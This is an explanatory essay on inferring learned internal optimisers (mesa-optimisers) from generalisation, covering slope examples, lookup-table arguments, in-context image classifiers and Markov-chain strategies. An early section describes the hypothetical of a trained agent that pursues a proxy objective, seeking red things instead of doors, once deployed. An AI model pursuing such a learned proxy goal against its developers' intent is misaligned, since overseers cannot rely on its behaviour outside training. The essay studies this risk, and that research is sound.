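# Inferring an internal learning algorithm from generalisation performance

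## What is inferred from generalisation, and what else could explain it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure, usually gradient descent, starts from random weights, then repeatedly measures the network's error on training data and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Writers on AI safety call this procedure the base optimiser. It is hard to tell from the weights how the trained network performs its task. Researchers can run the network on any input and read every intermediate value, but nothing is labelled as, for example, a planner or a table of answers.

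When a trained network does well on problems that were not in its training data, researchers often conclude that it must have learned a general procedure, such as a learning algorithm or a planner, that it runs internally. They have drawn this conclusion about networks that fit lines to points, solve mazes and solve box-pushing puzzles. In doing so, they tend to conflate three claims, even though each can be true when the next is false: that the network did not memorise its answers, that it runs a particular algorithm, and that this algorithm is an optimiser.

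Generalisation means doing well on inputs that were not in the training data. The mildest case is a new example, as when a network that learned to tell cats from dogs is shown a photograph of an unfamiliar cat. A more demanding case is a new task, where a task is one rule that the network has to learn from examples, such as one set of regression weights or one way of labelling images. An out-of-distribution test goes further by drawing the inputs or tasks from a different source than the training data, for example with larger mazes or a wider range of numbers.

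Some networks get better at a task as they are given more examples in their input, while their weights stay fixed. This is called in-context learning. Such a network has a learning algorithm in the functional sense, meaning that it maps examples and a query to a prediction that improves with more examples, regardless of how it computes that prediction.

Researchers can study the machinery by comparing the network's outputs with those of a reference algorithm, such as least squares. For planning, they look for behavioural signs, such as better play after extra time to compute. They can also look inside the network with a probe, a small model trained to read some quantity, such as the slope of a line, from the network's activations (the intermediate values it computes on a given input). A successful probe shows that the activations encode the quantity, but the network may not use it. To test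 whether it does, researchers can make a causal intervention, in which they change an activation or a connection and measure the effect on the output. If overwriting a slope of 2 with a slope of 1 halves the prediction, the network was using the slope. With enough interventions, they may isolate a circuit, a subset of components and connections that accounts for the behaviour.

### The definition of a mesa-optimiser

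*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplied the definition on which most of the later argument depends. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities (outputs, plans, policies) for those that score high on an objective the system represents explicitly. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through settings of the weights for ones with low error, and so is a chess program that looks ahead through sequences of moves. If gradient descent produces a network that is itself an optimiser, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimiser, after the Greek for "below". The term refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it.

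On this account, whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure. The account's example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very reliably but runs no search, because its designer did the searching. Similarly, training optimises image classifiers for low error, but they generally don't optimise anything themselves.

The distinction matters for safety because a mesa-optimiser has its own objective, and training selects it only by its outputs. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and its behaviour in the training mazes would not show which. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, an agent that seeks red things will navigate to those objects as skilfully as before.

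They also argued that varied tasks should favour search. Simple rules play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training has no need to produce a search there. In chess and Go that approach does not scale, and the best programs they knew of had a hand-written tree search. A search works out an answer for the position at hand, whereas rules that training fixes in advance have to hold up in every position that might arise. A small model makes the trade-off explicit. Suppose an environment has N different instances, each of which needs a completely distinct policy, and the base optimiser has P bits of optimisation power to spend, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Building a network that can do x bits of search for itself costs f(x) of those bits. The rest goes into tuning, which has to stretch over all N instances, while the network can point its own search entirely at the instance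 it faces. The power that reaches one instance is therefore

(P − f(x)) / N + x

and in the model the base optimiser settles on the x that makes this largest. It follows that one more bit of internal search is worth having as long as it costs the base optimiser fewer than N bits. With N = 10 the search has to come cheap. With N = 10 million almost any price will do.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and they also give reasons why training might produce heuristics instead of a search algorithm. A heuristic is a simple rule that gives good answers on some inputs without carrying out the general procedure. Developers usually use far more computation to train a network than to run it, which favours doing the optimisation during training and leaving the network with well-tuned heuristics. Pressure for quick answers also favours heuristics. Gradient descent works by small improvements,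 so it may never reach a search algorithm if a partial one is useless.

Even if the argument is right, it shows only that networks which search should generalise well. Inferring search from good generalisation also requires that few other things generalise as well as search does, and the toy model doesn't show this.

### The dispute over what counts

A year later, participants in an exchange on LessWrong, an online forum, read the definition very differently. In *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* (2020), Adam Scholl summarised an interview with Botvinick, director of neuroscience research at DeepMind, about a 2018 paper. Botvinick's group had used reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that lead to reward, to train recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one time step to the next. The training tasks were similar to one another, and many were bandit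 problems, in which a player chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. After training, the weights stayed fixed, but the networks still improved within each new problem. When the payouts switched between stable and volatile periods, the networks adjusted their learning rate much as people do, and it ended up far from the rate of the algorithm that trained them. Scholl considered this a relatively clear example of mesa-optimisation, and tentative evidence that training has a strong tendency to produce it.

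Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, answered that the result followed from elementary theory. A player who does not know which machine pays best has to try them and remember what happened, so any good policy depends on the history of observations, and reinforcement learning tends to find good policies. He was content to call the outcome a learning algorithm, but he objected to readers changing their minds over something they could have predicted. Hubinger agreed with him and also argued that the findings in Scholl's post were not evidence about the networks' internal structure, and so not really evidence about mesa-optimisation.

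Another commenter suggested a simple rule the networks might be following instead: with 90 per cent probability, pick the image that earned the most reward over the last ten steps, and otherwise pick at random. A network that follows this rule improves with experience but never evaluates a plan. A defender of the research replied that play-the-winner rules fall short of the optimum, and that researchers in the field think the networks track the statistics an ideal Bayesian player would need, partly because of how individual units fluctuate. This is a better argument because it uses evidence from inside the network, but the network could still be applying a very simple decision rule to those statistics, without any search.

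The underlying disagreement is about what "mesa-optimiser" means. On a wide reading, any learning procedure that a network acquires in training makes it a mesa-optimiser. But every capable agent has to adapt to what it observes, so the label adds little to "capable". On the narrow reading, only internal search counts. *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, another LessWrong post, contains the objection that humans would fail this test, because most human optimisation is implicit, although humans are supposed to be the standard example of mesa-optimisers (with evolution as the base optimiser). Hubinger and colleagues conceded that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition. They were also unsure whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent pursuit of a goal, the behaviour that originally worried them.

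Some researchers would rather drop the yes-or-no question. An experienced driver might compare two routes across town and ignore the rest out of habit, having formed that habit by comparing routes years ago. A network may similarly combine search with learned shortcuts. Many language models pass each input through a fixed stack of layers, so a search that repeats one step many times would need a new copy of that step for each repetition, and a mixture of shortcuts and fragments of search may be easier to learn. This seems likely enough as a description of large networks, but we still need a definition of search to identify the fragments. The inference from generalisation can also tell us something about search only on the narrow reading of "optimiser", because if every learned learner counts as an optimiser, the last step is true by definition and provides no evidence of search.

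### Four steps from performance to an optimiser

Written out, the inference goes like this.

1. The network does well on new tasks.
2. So it cannot have memorised them.
3. So it runs a learning algorithm.
4. So it contains an optimiser.

Whether a network does well on new tasks depends on what counts as new. A line with slope 2 is barely a new task for a network trained on lines with slopes of 1.9 and 2.1. Researchers have to show that the test tasks differ enough from the training tasks that similarity can't explain the score.

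A network that performs well on tasks that really are new cannot be relying on stored answers to those tasks. It could still be retrieving and adapting stored training tasks, which could account for much of its apparent learning.

In the functional sense, saying that a network "runs a learning algorithm" is a very weak claim, meaning only that its predictions improve with examples. The claim that it runs a specific algorithm, such as least squares or gradient descent, is stronger and needs evidence against every other procedure with similar outputs. For example, Garg and colleagues found that a network's in-context predictions come close to those of least squares. This is evidence about which function the network computes, but it does not show how the network computes it.

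Inferring that an internal learning algorithm is an optimiser requires further evidence that it represents candidate options, scores them, and chooses between them based on the scores, because many learning algorithms do none of these things.

### An example with three slopes

A small example shows the difficulty. A network receives the points (1, 2) and (2, 4) and has to predict y at x = 3. Every line in the task passes through the origin, so only the slope is unknown.

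Least squares picks the slope with the smallest total squared error. For a line through the origin, that slope is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares of x. Here that gives (2 + 8) / (1 + 4) = 2, so the prediction is 6.

Gradient descent approaches the same slope gradually. If it minimises half the summed squared error, starting from slope 0 with a step size of 0.1, each step replaces the slope w with w − 0.1 × (5w − 10). The first three steps give slopes of 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and predictions of 3, 4.5 and 5.25. With more steps, the slope approaches 2 and the prediction approaches 6.

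The network may instead have stored three slopes from its training, −2, 0 and 2. It would then compute the total squared error of each slope on the two points, getting 80, 20 and 0, and use the slope 2 to predict 6.

An observer who sees only the prediction of 6 can't tell which of these methods produced it. If the points are instead (1, 1.5) and (2, 3), least squares gives a slope of 1.5 and predicts 4.5, as does gradient descent if it runs long enough. The network that chooses among stored slopes has none that fits exactly. The nearest is still 2, with a squared error of 1.25, so the network predicts 6 again, and this prediction distinguishes it from the other methods.

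The example also shows that learning and optimising are different things. The network with the stored slopes cannot learn a slope it has not stored, but it scores each stored slope and keeps the best, which is search in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues, though on a tiny scale. The least-squares formula handles any slope without considering options. So evidence that a network has learned something general, rather than picking from a store, may even count against its being an optimiser.

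### The rival explanations

Five other explanations can fit good performance on new tasks, and the slopes serve to illustrate them.

A network may have memorised tasks, so that it answers from the query alone and ignores the examples. If almost every line in training had slope 2, a network could score very well by doubling x. Researchers can detect this by changing the examples while keeping the query the same.

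In task identification, the network uses the examples to work out which training task is present and then applies a stored answer, as with the three stored slopes. With more stored answers, this becomes hard to distinguish from learning. If the network stores 401 slopes, spaced 0.01 apart from −2 to 2, and chooses the best one, its predictions at x = 3 are within 0.015 of least squares, provided the least-squares slope lies in that range. Only a line with a slope well outside the range, such as 5, would show the difference clearly. Task diversity, the number of distinct tasks in training, therefore matters because storing answers to a large enough variety of tasks would take up much of the network's capacity.

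A network could also learn a rule that works only on the training distribution. Suppose the examples are always at x = 1 and x = 2 and the query is always at x = 3. Adding the two outputs gives the right answer for every slope w, because w + 2w = 3w. A network that does this passes the test with 4.5 and works for other slopes it never saw, but it fails if the query moves to x = 5.

A collection of heuristics applies different rules to different inputs. One rule divides the last point's y by its x and multiplies the result by the query. This gives the right answer when the points lie exactly on a line. On noisy points it is less accurate than least squares, and it is badly wrong when the last x is close to zero, but another rule could handle those inputs. A few dozen rules of this kind might do well on an average test even though no part of the network carries out a general algorithm.

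The last alternative explanation is a different algorithm with the same outputs. The table below gives each procedure's prediction at x = 3. Gradient descent with many steps and the least-squares formula agree on every set of points.

| Procedure | (1, 2) and (2, 4) | (1, 1.5) and (2, 3) | (1, 2) and (2, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares formula | 6 | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| Gradient descent, many steps | 6 | 4.5 | 7.2 |
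| Gradient descent, three steps | 5.25 | 3.94 | 6.3 |
| Best of the stored slopes −2, 0, 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Sum of the two outputs | 6 | 4.5 | 7 |
| Last point's y/x, times 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 7.5 |

Only the noisy points in the last column separate least squares from the two shortcuts, and even those don't distinguish the formula from the long run of gradient descent. A researcher could distinguish these two by looking inside the model for the intermediate slopes 1, 1.5 and 1.75. Sometimes an unusual input will also distinguish them. With the points (3, 6) and (4, 8) and the same step size of 0.1, gradient descent overshoots, going from 0 to 5 to −2.5 to 8.75, while the formula still returns 2.

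### How much a passed test is worth

A passed test favours whichever explanation made the pass more probable. The strength of this evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a pass under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. The odds of the first explanation against the second after the test are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio.

Passing a test on new tasks is weak evidence that a network contains an optimiser if rival explanations would produce a pass nearly as often. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of an optimiser starts at 50 per cent, and that an optimiser would pass the test with probability 0.95 and the rival explanations, taken together, with probability 0.90. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so a pass raises the probability of an optimiser to only about 51 per cent. If the network also passes a second, independent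 test, which an optimiser would pass with probability 0.9 and its rivals with probability 0.1, the ratio for that test is 9 and the probability rises to about 90 per cent.

Additional weak tests do not help much. Ten passes at a ratio of 1.06 would raise the figure to about 63 per cent if the tests were independent, but they rarely are. If a rule works for one new slope because the examples are always at 1 and 2, it will work for the next new slope for the same reason.

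In practice, the probability of passing under the rival explanations is hard to estimate because the researcher must first think of the rivals. The points (1, 1.5) and (2, 3) are a strong test against three stored slopes, but they cannot rule out adding the outputs. A researcher who considered only the stored slopes would set this probability far too low and be much too confident in the conclusion. General arguments that training on varied tasks favours search affect the starting odds but do not strengthen a weak test.

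### Block's lookup table

Philosophers discussed a version of this problem long before networks were trained to learn in context. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) argued against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever one hears. He imagined an hour-long typed conversation. Only finitely many strings of sentences could be typed in that time, so a large team could in principle list all those in which one party's replies are sensible. A simple machine stores this list. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, it looks for strings that begin with A, B, C, and so on. The machine can respond sensibly to anything the judge types, yet in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He compared it to a man who plays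 two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

One objection to Block's lookup-table machine is that it could not exist. Block calculates that, with 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and a hundred sentences to the hour, an hour of conversation allows 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that logical possibility is enough for him because his target is a claim about what the word "intelligence" means, but that answer is not available to someone asking what a real network is doing. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, reports that Copeland and Proudfoot made a similar point on Turing's behalf. As they read him, Turing claimed only that a machine which does well in his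 conversation test actually thinks, and a table too large to exist or search in the real world does not refute that.

McDermott objects instead that the table need not come from people writing down replies. If a computational model of a mind were possible, purely mechanical rules for transforming programs could in principle turn it into the table, and he thinks it would then be hard to deny the table whatever mental states the original had. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, another published reply, finds the fault in the machine's linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. Hector Levesque (2009), in *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, argues that even much simpler conversational behaviour is too complex to produce without the appropriate mental qualities. These disputes are about when to credit something with a mind, while the narrower question about networks is whether they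 search when they run. If training did all the searching and left a table behind, the network does not, and on the 2019 definition it is not an optimiser, however sophisticated the process that filled the table.

The argument from size can be made exact. Alfred Harwood, in *Ruling out lookup tables*, considers a black box whose program has a known length. A table needs an entry for every input and output that the box gets right, so it grows with the number of tests, while a program that computes the function stays the same length. With m entries in all, of which the i-th distinct entry occurs n_i times, the most compact encoding takes

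L = Σ n_i log₂(m / n_i)

bits. If no entry repeats, this comes to m log₂ m. Harwood's example is a program of a million bits that appears to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string. About 31,500 correct answers make some 63,000 entries, which no longer fit into a million bits, so the program is not a lookup table. By the same formula, a network with a million weights of 16 bits each could not hold much more than 400,000 distinct pairs, leaving aside the code that runs it. Many networks face input spaces far larger than that, and for them a pure table is out of the question.

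This excludes only a lookup table. It does not exclude the shortcut that adds two outputs, which has no table, or the network with the stored slopes, which needs room for only three numbers. Harwood points out that the box may still contain a different function that agrees with the expected one on the inputs tested, or a hybrid that first simplifies the input, for example by taking the remainder after division by ten, and then looks up the result in a small table. A commenter on the post added that, for anyone who wants to predict what the box will do next, knowing which algorithm it uses is almost always more important than knowing whether it uses a lookup table or an algorithm.

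## Image classifiers trained on thousands of scrambled tasks

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, trained networks that do well at classifying unfamiliar images under labels that change from one sequence to the next. Stored answers are little help in this task. As the researchers gave a network more labelled images, its accuracy on the next image rose with each example, which they wrote "suggests we have learned a learning algorithm".

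They use "learning algorithm" in the functional sense, so a rising curve on new tasks nearly meets the definition by itself. How much we can infer from the curve about the procedure inside the network depends on how they made the tasks.

The networks are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer passes a sequence through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets each position use information from the others. It scores every available position, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the information at those positions.

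### Thousands of tasks from one dataset

Kirsch and colleagues started from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in ten classes. To make a task, they drew a random matrix A and a random permutation ρ of the ten labels, then replaced every image x with Ax and every label y with ρ(y). They treated each image as a list of N pixel values and drew each entry of A from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/N. Each value in the projected image is therefore a random weighted sum of all the original pixels, and the image looks like noise to a person. The permutation might put all the sevens in class 3 and all the ones in class 8.

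A and ρ are fixed within a task, so all images of a seven in that task still share a label. Both change between tasks, so what the network memorises about sevens in one task does not help it in the next.

In training, the network reads a sequence of 100 images from one task and predicts the label of each before it receives the answer. Gradient descent adjusts the weights θ to reduce

J(θ) = E_D [ Σ_j ℓ( f_θ(D_{1:j−1}, x_j), y_j ) ]

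where D is a sequence from a randomly drawn task, and f_θ(D_{1:j−1}, x_j) is the prediction for image x_j after the j − 1 labelled images before it. The loss ℓ is the cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Because the sum covers all 100 positions, a network does best if it is right as early in the sequence as possible. The objective leaves open how it uses the examples to get there.

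Kirsch and colleagues tested the network, with its weights fixed, on unseen images scrambled with either a projection from training or a new one. They also tested it on scrambled images from other datasets, including Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothes) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles).

### Three phases as the number of tasks grows

To find out when learning appears, the researchers trained separate networks on different numbers of tasks. For each network, they subtracted the accuracy on the first image of a sequence from the accuracy on the last. They did this for training tasks, new scrambles of the same dataset, and scrambles of a different dataset.

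| Phase | Task from training | New task, same dataset | New task, different dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task memorisation | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Task identification | Gain | No gain | No gain |
| General learning | Gain | Gain | Gain |

When trained on few tasks, the network classifies images from those tasks correctly from the first image, so seeing examples doesn't improve its accuracy. When trained on more tasks, it needs some examples to identify which task it has been given, but it has no stored answer for a new scramble and doesn't improve on it with examples. When trained on enough tasks, it improves with examples on new scrambles and also on pictures of clothes.

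Comparing familiar and new tasks is a strong test for task identification. It is stronger here than in the earlier example with slopes, because a new slope can lie close to a stored one. A random projection of a 3,072-value image has more than nine million entries, so a new projection resembles none of the thousands in training, and a classifier stored for one projection is useless for another.

Kirsch and colleagues' networks needed at least 8,192 tasks to become general learners, though the number depends on the set-up. Some runs with a smaller network reached the general solution at about 6,000 tasks, while networks in another experiment still memorised when trained on 16,384. Near the boundary, almost every network ended with either the high training loss of a memoriser or the lower loss of a general learner, and with more tasks all of them ended with the lower loss. This suggests that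 training moves between two distinct solutions, but it does not show what the general solution is. Later researchers found a similar threshold in linear regression, and in networks trained on Markov chains they found that the memorising and generalising phases used different circuits.

### Scores on other datasets

Kirsch and colleagues trained image classifiers on scrambled MNIST and measured their accuracy on the hundredth image, after 99 labelled examples. Guessing would score about 10 per cent.

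| Method | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR10 | Random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 73.70% | 62.24% | 19.40% | 100% |
| Gradient descent | 70.31% | 50.78% | 14.84% | 100% |
| VSML | 79.04% | 68.49% | 24.09% | 100% |
| LSTM | 25.39% | 28.12% | 12.11% | 58.72% |

An LSTM is a recurrent network that must fit everything it has read into a fixed-size memory. VSML, an earlier system that Kirsch helped design, uses many small LSTMs that share their weights, which makes it harder for the system to memorise particular tasks. The transformer scored fairly close to VSML without this constraint.

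On Fashion MNIST, a transformer trained only on digits did as well as one trained on Fashion MNIST itself, so it had plainly learned something that does not depend on what digits look like. The gap between the transferred and directly trained transformers was larger in the other direction, from clothes to digits.

The transformer's lead over gradient descent is less informative than it appears, because the baseline is weak. Kirsch and colleagues tried several versions on MNIST, and the one that learned fastest was a classifier with no hidden layer, updated once after each example. The difference in scores suggests that the transformer was not imitating this procedure. It might still be running gradient descent for several steps, or doing something unrelated.

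### Copying the label of the most similar image

Nearest-neighbour classification, a much simpler rule, would also produce a rising curve and transfer between datasets. It copies the label of the earlier image most similar to the query, and it works on scrambled images because random projection roughly preserves the distances between them.

To see why, let v be the pixel-by-pixel difference between two images. After projection the difference is Av. Each of its N entries has mean 0 and variance |v|²/N, so its expected squared length is N × |v|²/N = |v|², the same as before. For their learning curves, Kirsch and colleagues scaled the images to 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. At that size, projection typically changes the squared distance by about 2.6 per cent, so images that were close together stay close together.

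The rule also works with shuffled labels, because it copies a label from the same task, where the labels are already shuffled. If the closest image is a seven and this task puts sevens in class 3, the rule outputs 3. More examples make a close match more likely, so accuracy rises. The rule contains no information about digits and would work equally well on images of shirts, since those also tend to resemble each other.

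Kirsch and colleagues compared their transformer with two methods based on gradient descent and with other in-context learners, but not with nearest neighbours. A rough comparison comes from *Dataset Distillation* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2018), a study of how far a training set can shrink. Its nearest-neighbour baseline used 100 randomly chosen images and scored 71.5 per cent on MNIST and 18.8 per cent on CIFAR10, close to the transformer's 73.70 and 19.40 per cent. But the conditions differed. Wang and colleagues used exactly ten images per class, did not scramble them, and reported the best result across two distance measures and either one or three neighbours. They also gave no figure for Fashion MNIST, where the transformer beat gradient descent by more than 11 points.

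The perfect score on random data fits the nearest-neighbour rule too. Each random dataset contained only ten images of pure noise with random labels. No procedure can infer the label of a new noise image, so a score of 100 per cent is possible only because the images repeat. If the sequence draws from the ten at random, the chance that the hundredth image has not appeared before is 0.9^99, or about 3 in 100,000. The task therefore tests whether the network can recognise an exact repeat within the sequence and recall its label, and the gradient-descent baseline also passes this test.

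Two other results are weak evidence for the same conclusion. When Kirsch and colleagues replaced raw pixels with features from a network trained on ordinary photographs, accuracy on CIFAR10 after about 100 examples rose to around 45 per cent. Such features place pictures of similar things close together, which a nearest-neighbour rule needs, but most other classifiers would benefit too. They also found that performance depended more on how much memory a network had while reading the sequence than on its number of weights. This fits a nearest-neighbour rule, which has to store every example, but a network that trains a classifier internally also needs memory to store the classifier.

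### How attention can find a neighbour

*One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) proves that gradient descent can produce this rule in a transformer with a single attention layer. The inputs are vectors of length one, so the nearest neighbour is the example with the largest inner product with the query. The layer multiplies each inner product by a learned factor and uses the results as attention scores. If three examples have inner products of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 with the query, a factor of 1 gives the closest example a weight of 0.41, and the prediction is a weighted average of all three labels. A factor of 50 raises that weight to 0.99, so the layer in effect copies the closest example's label.

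Li and colleagues showed that, from a suitable starting point and with enough examples, gradient descent brings the training loss to zero. The trained layer also behaves like a nearest-neighbour classifier on data from other distributions, as long as the inputs still have length one, the labels are bounded and the query is not almost equally close to examples with different labels. But they trained it on tasks where the correct answer was defined as the label of the nearest neighbour. In Kirsch and colleagues' tasks, the correct answer is the true class of the image, so a better rule would have improved performance if training had found one.

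A transformer can also base its prediction on several neighbours. *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a construction that selects one neighbour at a time, adds its label to a running total, and lowers its score so that the next closest example is selected next. With chain-of-thought, the network writes out these intermediate totals before it answers. The image classifiers had to answer without writing out intermediate steps, although they usually had four layers rather than one.

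*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) suggests instead that transformers may learn to classify in context by kernel gradient descent. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. If a classifier starts with equal probabilities for all classes, one step of kernel gradient descent ranks each class by the total similarity of its examples to the query. A similarity-weighted vote among neighbours produces the same ranking, so the two methods give different answers only after further steps, when gradient descent begins to correct its errors on the examples.

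### Controls and evidence from inside similar networks

Researchers can test whether a model uses the nearest-neighbour rule by running the rule on the same data and comparing the scores. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023) did this in *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* for transformers that learn logical rules from examples. On conjunctions, such as "the second and seventh bits are 1 and the sixth is 0", nearest neighbours scored 81.3 per cent and the transformer 100 per cent, so the transformer must have been doing something else. Nearest neighbours makes errors because most of the 28 bits are irrelevant to a short conjunction but still affect the distance between inputs. When the researchers instead trained a transformer on tasks in which the nearest neighbour's label was correct, it also scored 100 per cent, so the same design can learn either behaviour.

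Changing a label would be an even more direct test for the image classifiers. Suppose a sequence contains twelve images of the digit seven, all labelled 3, and a researcher relabels the one closest to the query as 5. A rule that copies the nearest neighbour's label will switch its answer to 5. A classifier fitted to all the examples, or a vote among many neighbours, should usually stay with 3. Kirsch and colleagues report neither this test nor a nearest-neighbour baseline.

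They did not examine the mechanism inside their networks either, and no later study seems to have done so. In smaller transformers that learn to label images from examples, researchers have found a matching-and-copying mechanism called an induction circuit. As *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) describes it, a first layer joins each input with the label that follows it. A second layer compares the query with these pairs, attends strongly to the one that matches, and copies its label. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) studied how such circuits form in two-layer networks trained on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, partly by setting the outputs of chosen attention components to zero.

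This circuit would suit the sequences that Kirsch and colleagues used. Each position in their input holds an image and the label of the previous image, so the network must join each image to its own label before it can match and copy. But the Omniglot task was much easier. Each sequence contained two labelled characters, and in most experiments each character had only one drawing, so the correct example was identical to the query. Digits drawn by different writers require approximate matching, and a circuit that matches only identical images may not be enough.

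Matching can also transfer to very different data. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), a network first learned to match and copy random vectors. With its attention and feed-forward layers frozen, it could still learn to label Omniglot characters, even though those layers had never processed an image. Although the query was again an exact copy of one of the examples, the result makes transfer between datasets weaker evidence of a sophisticated learning algorithm.

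### Learning without an optimiser

A nearest-neighbour rule is a general learning algorithm in the functional sense. Whether it is also an optimiser is less obvious. It compares options and keeps the best, but the options are the examples in the input, and the score is their similarity to the query. The rule never forms a candidate classifier or checks how well one predicts the labels, whereas the network with three stored slopes scored each slope by its error. A similarity-weighted vote doesn't choose between options at all. One could still describe the nearest-neighbour rule as a very small search, but its objective would be similarity to the query, which is far from the kind of objective that worried Hubinger and colleagues.

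Ruling out nearest neighbours would still not show that the network uses an optimiser. It could compare the query with the average image of each class, or use a formula like the one for least squares, and neither procedure involves a search. In *Iterative Amortized Inference*, Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) note that some researchers have found that in-context learners behave like gradient descent under certain assumptions, but that it remains unclear how far those findings extend beyond specific set-ups. Better evidence that the image classifiers use an optimiser would be to find a series of intermediate classifiers in the activations, each with a lower error on the examples than the one before, and to show that altering one of them changes the final answer.

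## Next-state prediction on Markov chains

Predicting the next state of a Markov chain is a simple enough task that researchers can write down the plausible strategies as formulas in advance, compare the network with each one, and then look inside the network for the mechanism. With the image classifiers, they had to guess which simpler rules might explain a rising score.

A Markov chain moves at random among a fixed set of states, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. A table of transition probabilities describes the chain completely. This one has two states, A and B, and usually switches between them:

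| Current state | Next is A | Next is B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Exchanging the two columns of probabilities gives a chain that usually stays in its current state. Both chains spend half their time in each state, so only the order of the states distinguishes them.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small two-layer transformers on Markov chains with ten states. Each layer had an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. They drew K random transition tables and kept them fixed. For each training sequence, they picked one of these tables and generated up to 256 states from it. The network had to predict each next state from the states before it. They tested the network on sequences from new tables drawn from the same distribution.

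### Four strategies

The set-up comes from Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024). *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* found that four strategies account for almost everything such networks do. Each strategy uses the frequencies of either single states or transitions. Each also either estimates the answer from the sequence alone or works out which training chain produced the sequence. Gibson and colleagues call the first approach generalising and the second, which is task identification, memorising.

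- 1-Gen predicts each state according to how often it has occurred, with probability (count + 1) / (n + C), where n is the length of the sequence and C the number of states. The added 1 stops a state that has not yet appeared from getting probability zero.
- 2-Gen does the same using only what followed earlier occurrences of the current state.
- 1-Mem weights each stored table by how well its long-run state frequencies fit the sequence, then averages the tables' predictions for the current state.
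- 2-Mem weights the stored tables by how probable they make the observed transitions, and averages in the same way.

Suppose a network has stored the switching chain and the staying chain, reads A B A B A B A B, and must predict the probability that the next state is A. Half the states so far are A, so 1-Gen gives (4 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.5. A has followed B all three times, so 2-Gen gives (3 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.8. The state frequencies do not favour either stored chain, so 1-Mem averages the two chains' probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, to get 0.5. Each of the seven switches is four times as probable under the switching chain, which makes the odds 16,384 to 1 in its favour, so 2-Mem gives 0.8.

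The sequence A B B A B B A B B fits neither stored chain well, and it separates all four strategies.

| Strategy | After A B A B A B A B | After A B B A B B A B B |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 2-Gen | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| 1-Mem | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2-Mem | 0.80 | 0.76 |

B has now led to A twice and to B three times, and 2-Gen bases its prediction on those counts. For 2-Mem, five switches and three repeats favour the switching chain by 16 to 1. If the pattern continued, 2-Gen's predicted probability of A after B would approach 0.5, the true value. 2-Mem's would approach 0.8, because more data would increase the weight it gives to the switching chain, even though that chain did not produce the sequence.

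On training chains, however, 2-Mem does better, because recognising a known chain takes less data than estimating a table. With 128 stored chains, Gibson and colleagues found that 2-Mem came close to its best performance after about 100 states, while 2-Gen needed about 10,000 to match it. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes both as Bayesian predictors with different priors. 2-Mem's prior covers only the tasks seen in training, while 2-Gen's covers any task from the source. The same division applies to regression and classification.

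### Comparing predictions on seen and unseen chains

To find out which strategy a network was using, Gibson and colleagues measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each strategy's predictions p and the network's predictions q. For one prediction this is

Σ p log(p / q)

summed over the possible next states, and it is zero only when the two agree. They averaged it over every position in a sequence, then over many sequences, and gave equal weight to training chains and new chains:

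D = ½ D(training chains) + ½ D(new chains)

In the two-state example, a network that follows 2-Gen diverges from 2-Mem by almost zero on the first sequence and by 0.23 on the second. The two strategies nearly agree on long sequences from training chains, so most of the evidence for telling them apart comes from the new chains.

The networks' predictions were almost always close to those of one of the four strategies. Early in training, networks followed 1-Gen for nearly every number of chains K. Those trained on few chains then moved to 1-Mem and gradually to 2-Mem, while those trained on many chains switched abruptly to 2-Gen. At intermediate K, networks reached 2-Gen and later drifted to 2-Mem.

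Park and colleagues had produced much the same map with two other tests. In the first, they shuffled the states in the input, which preserves their frequencies but destroys the transitions, and measured how much worse the predictions became. In the second, they gave the network a sequence from a new chain, inferred a transition table from its predictions, and compared that table with the training tables and with an equal number of new random ones. If the network relies on stored chains, its table is closer to the training tables than to the random ones.

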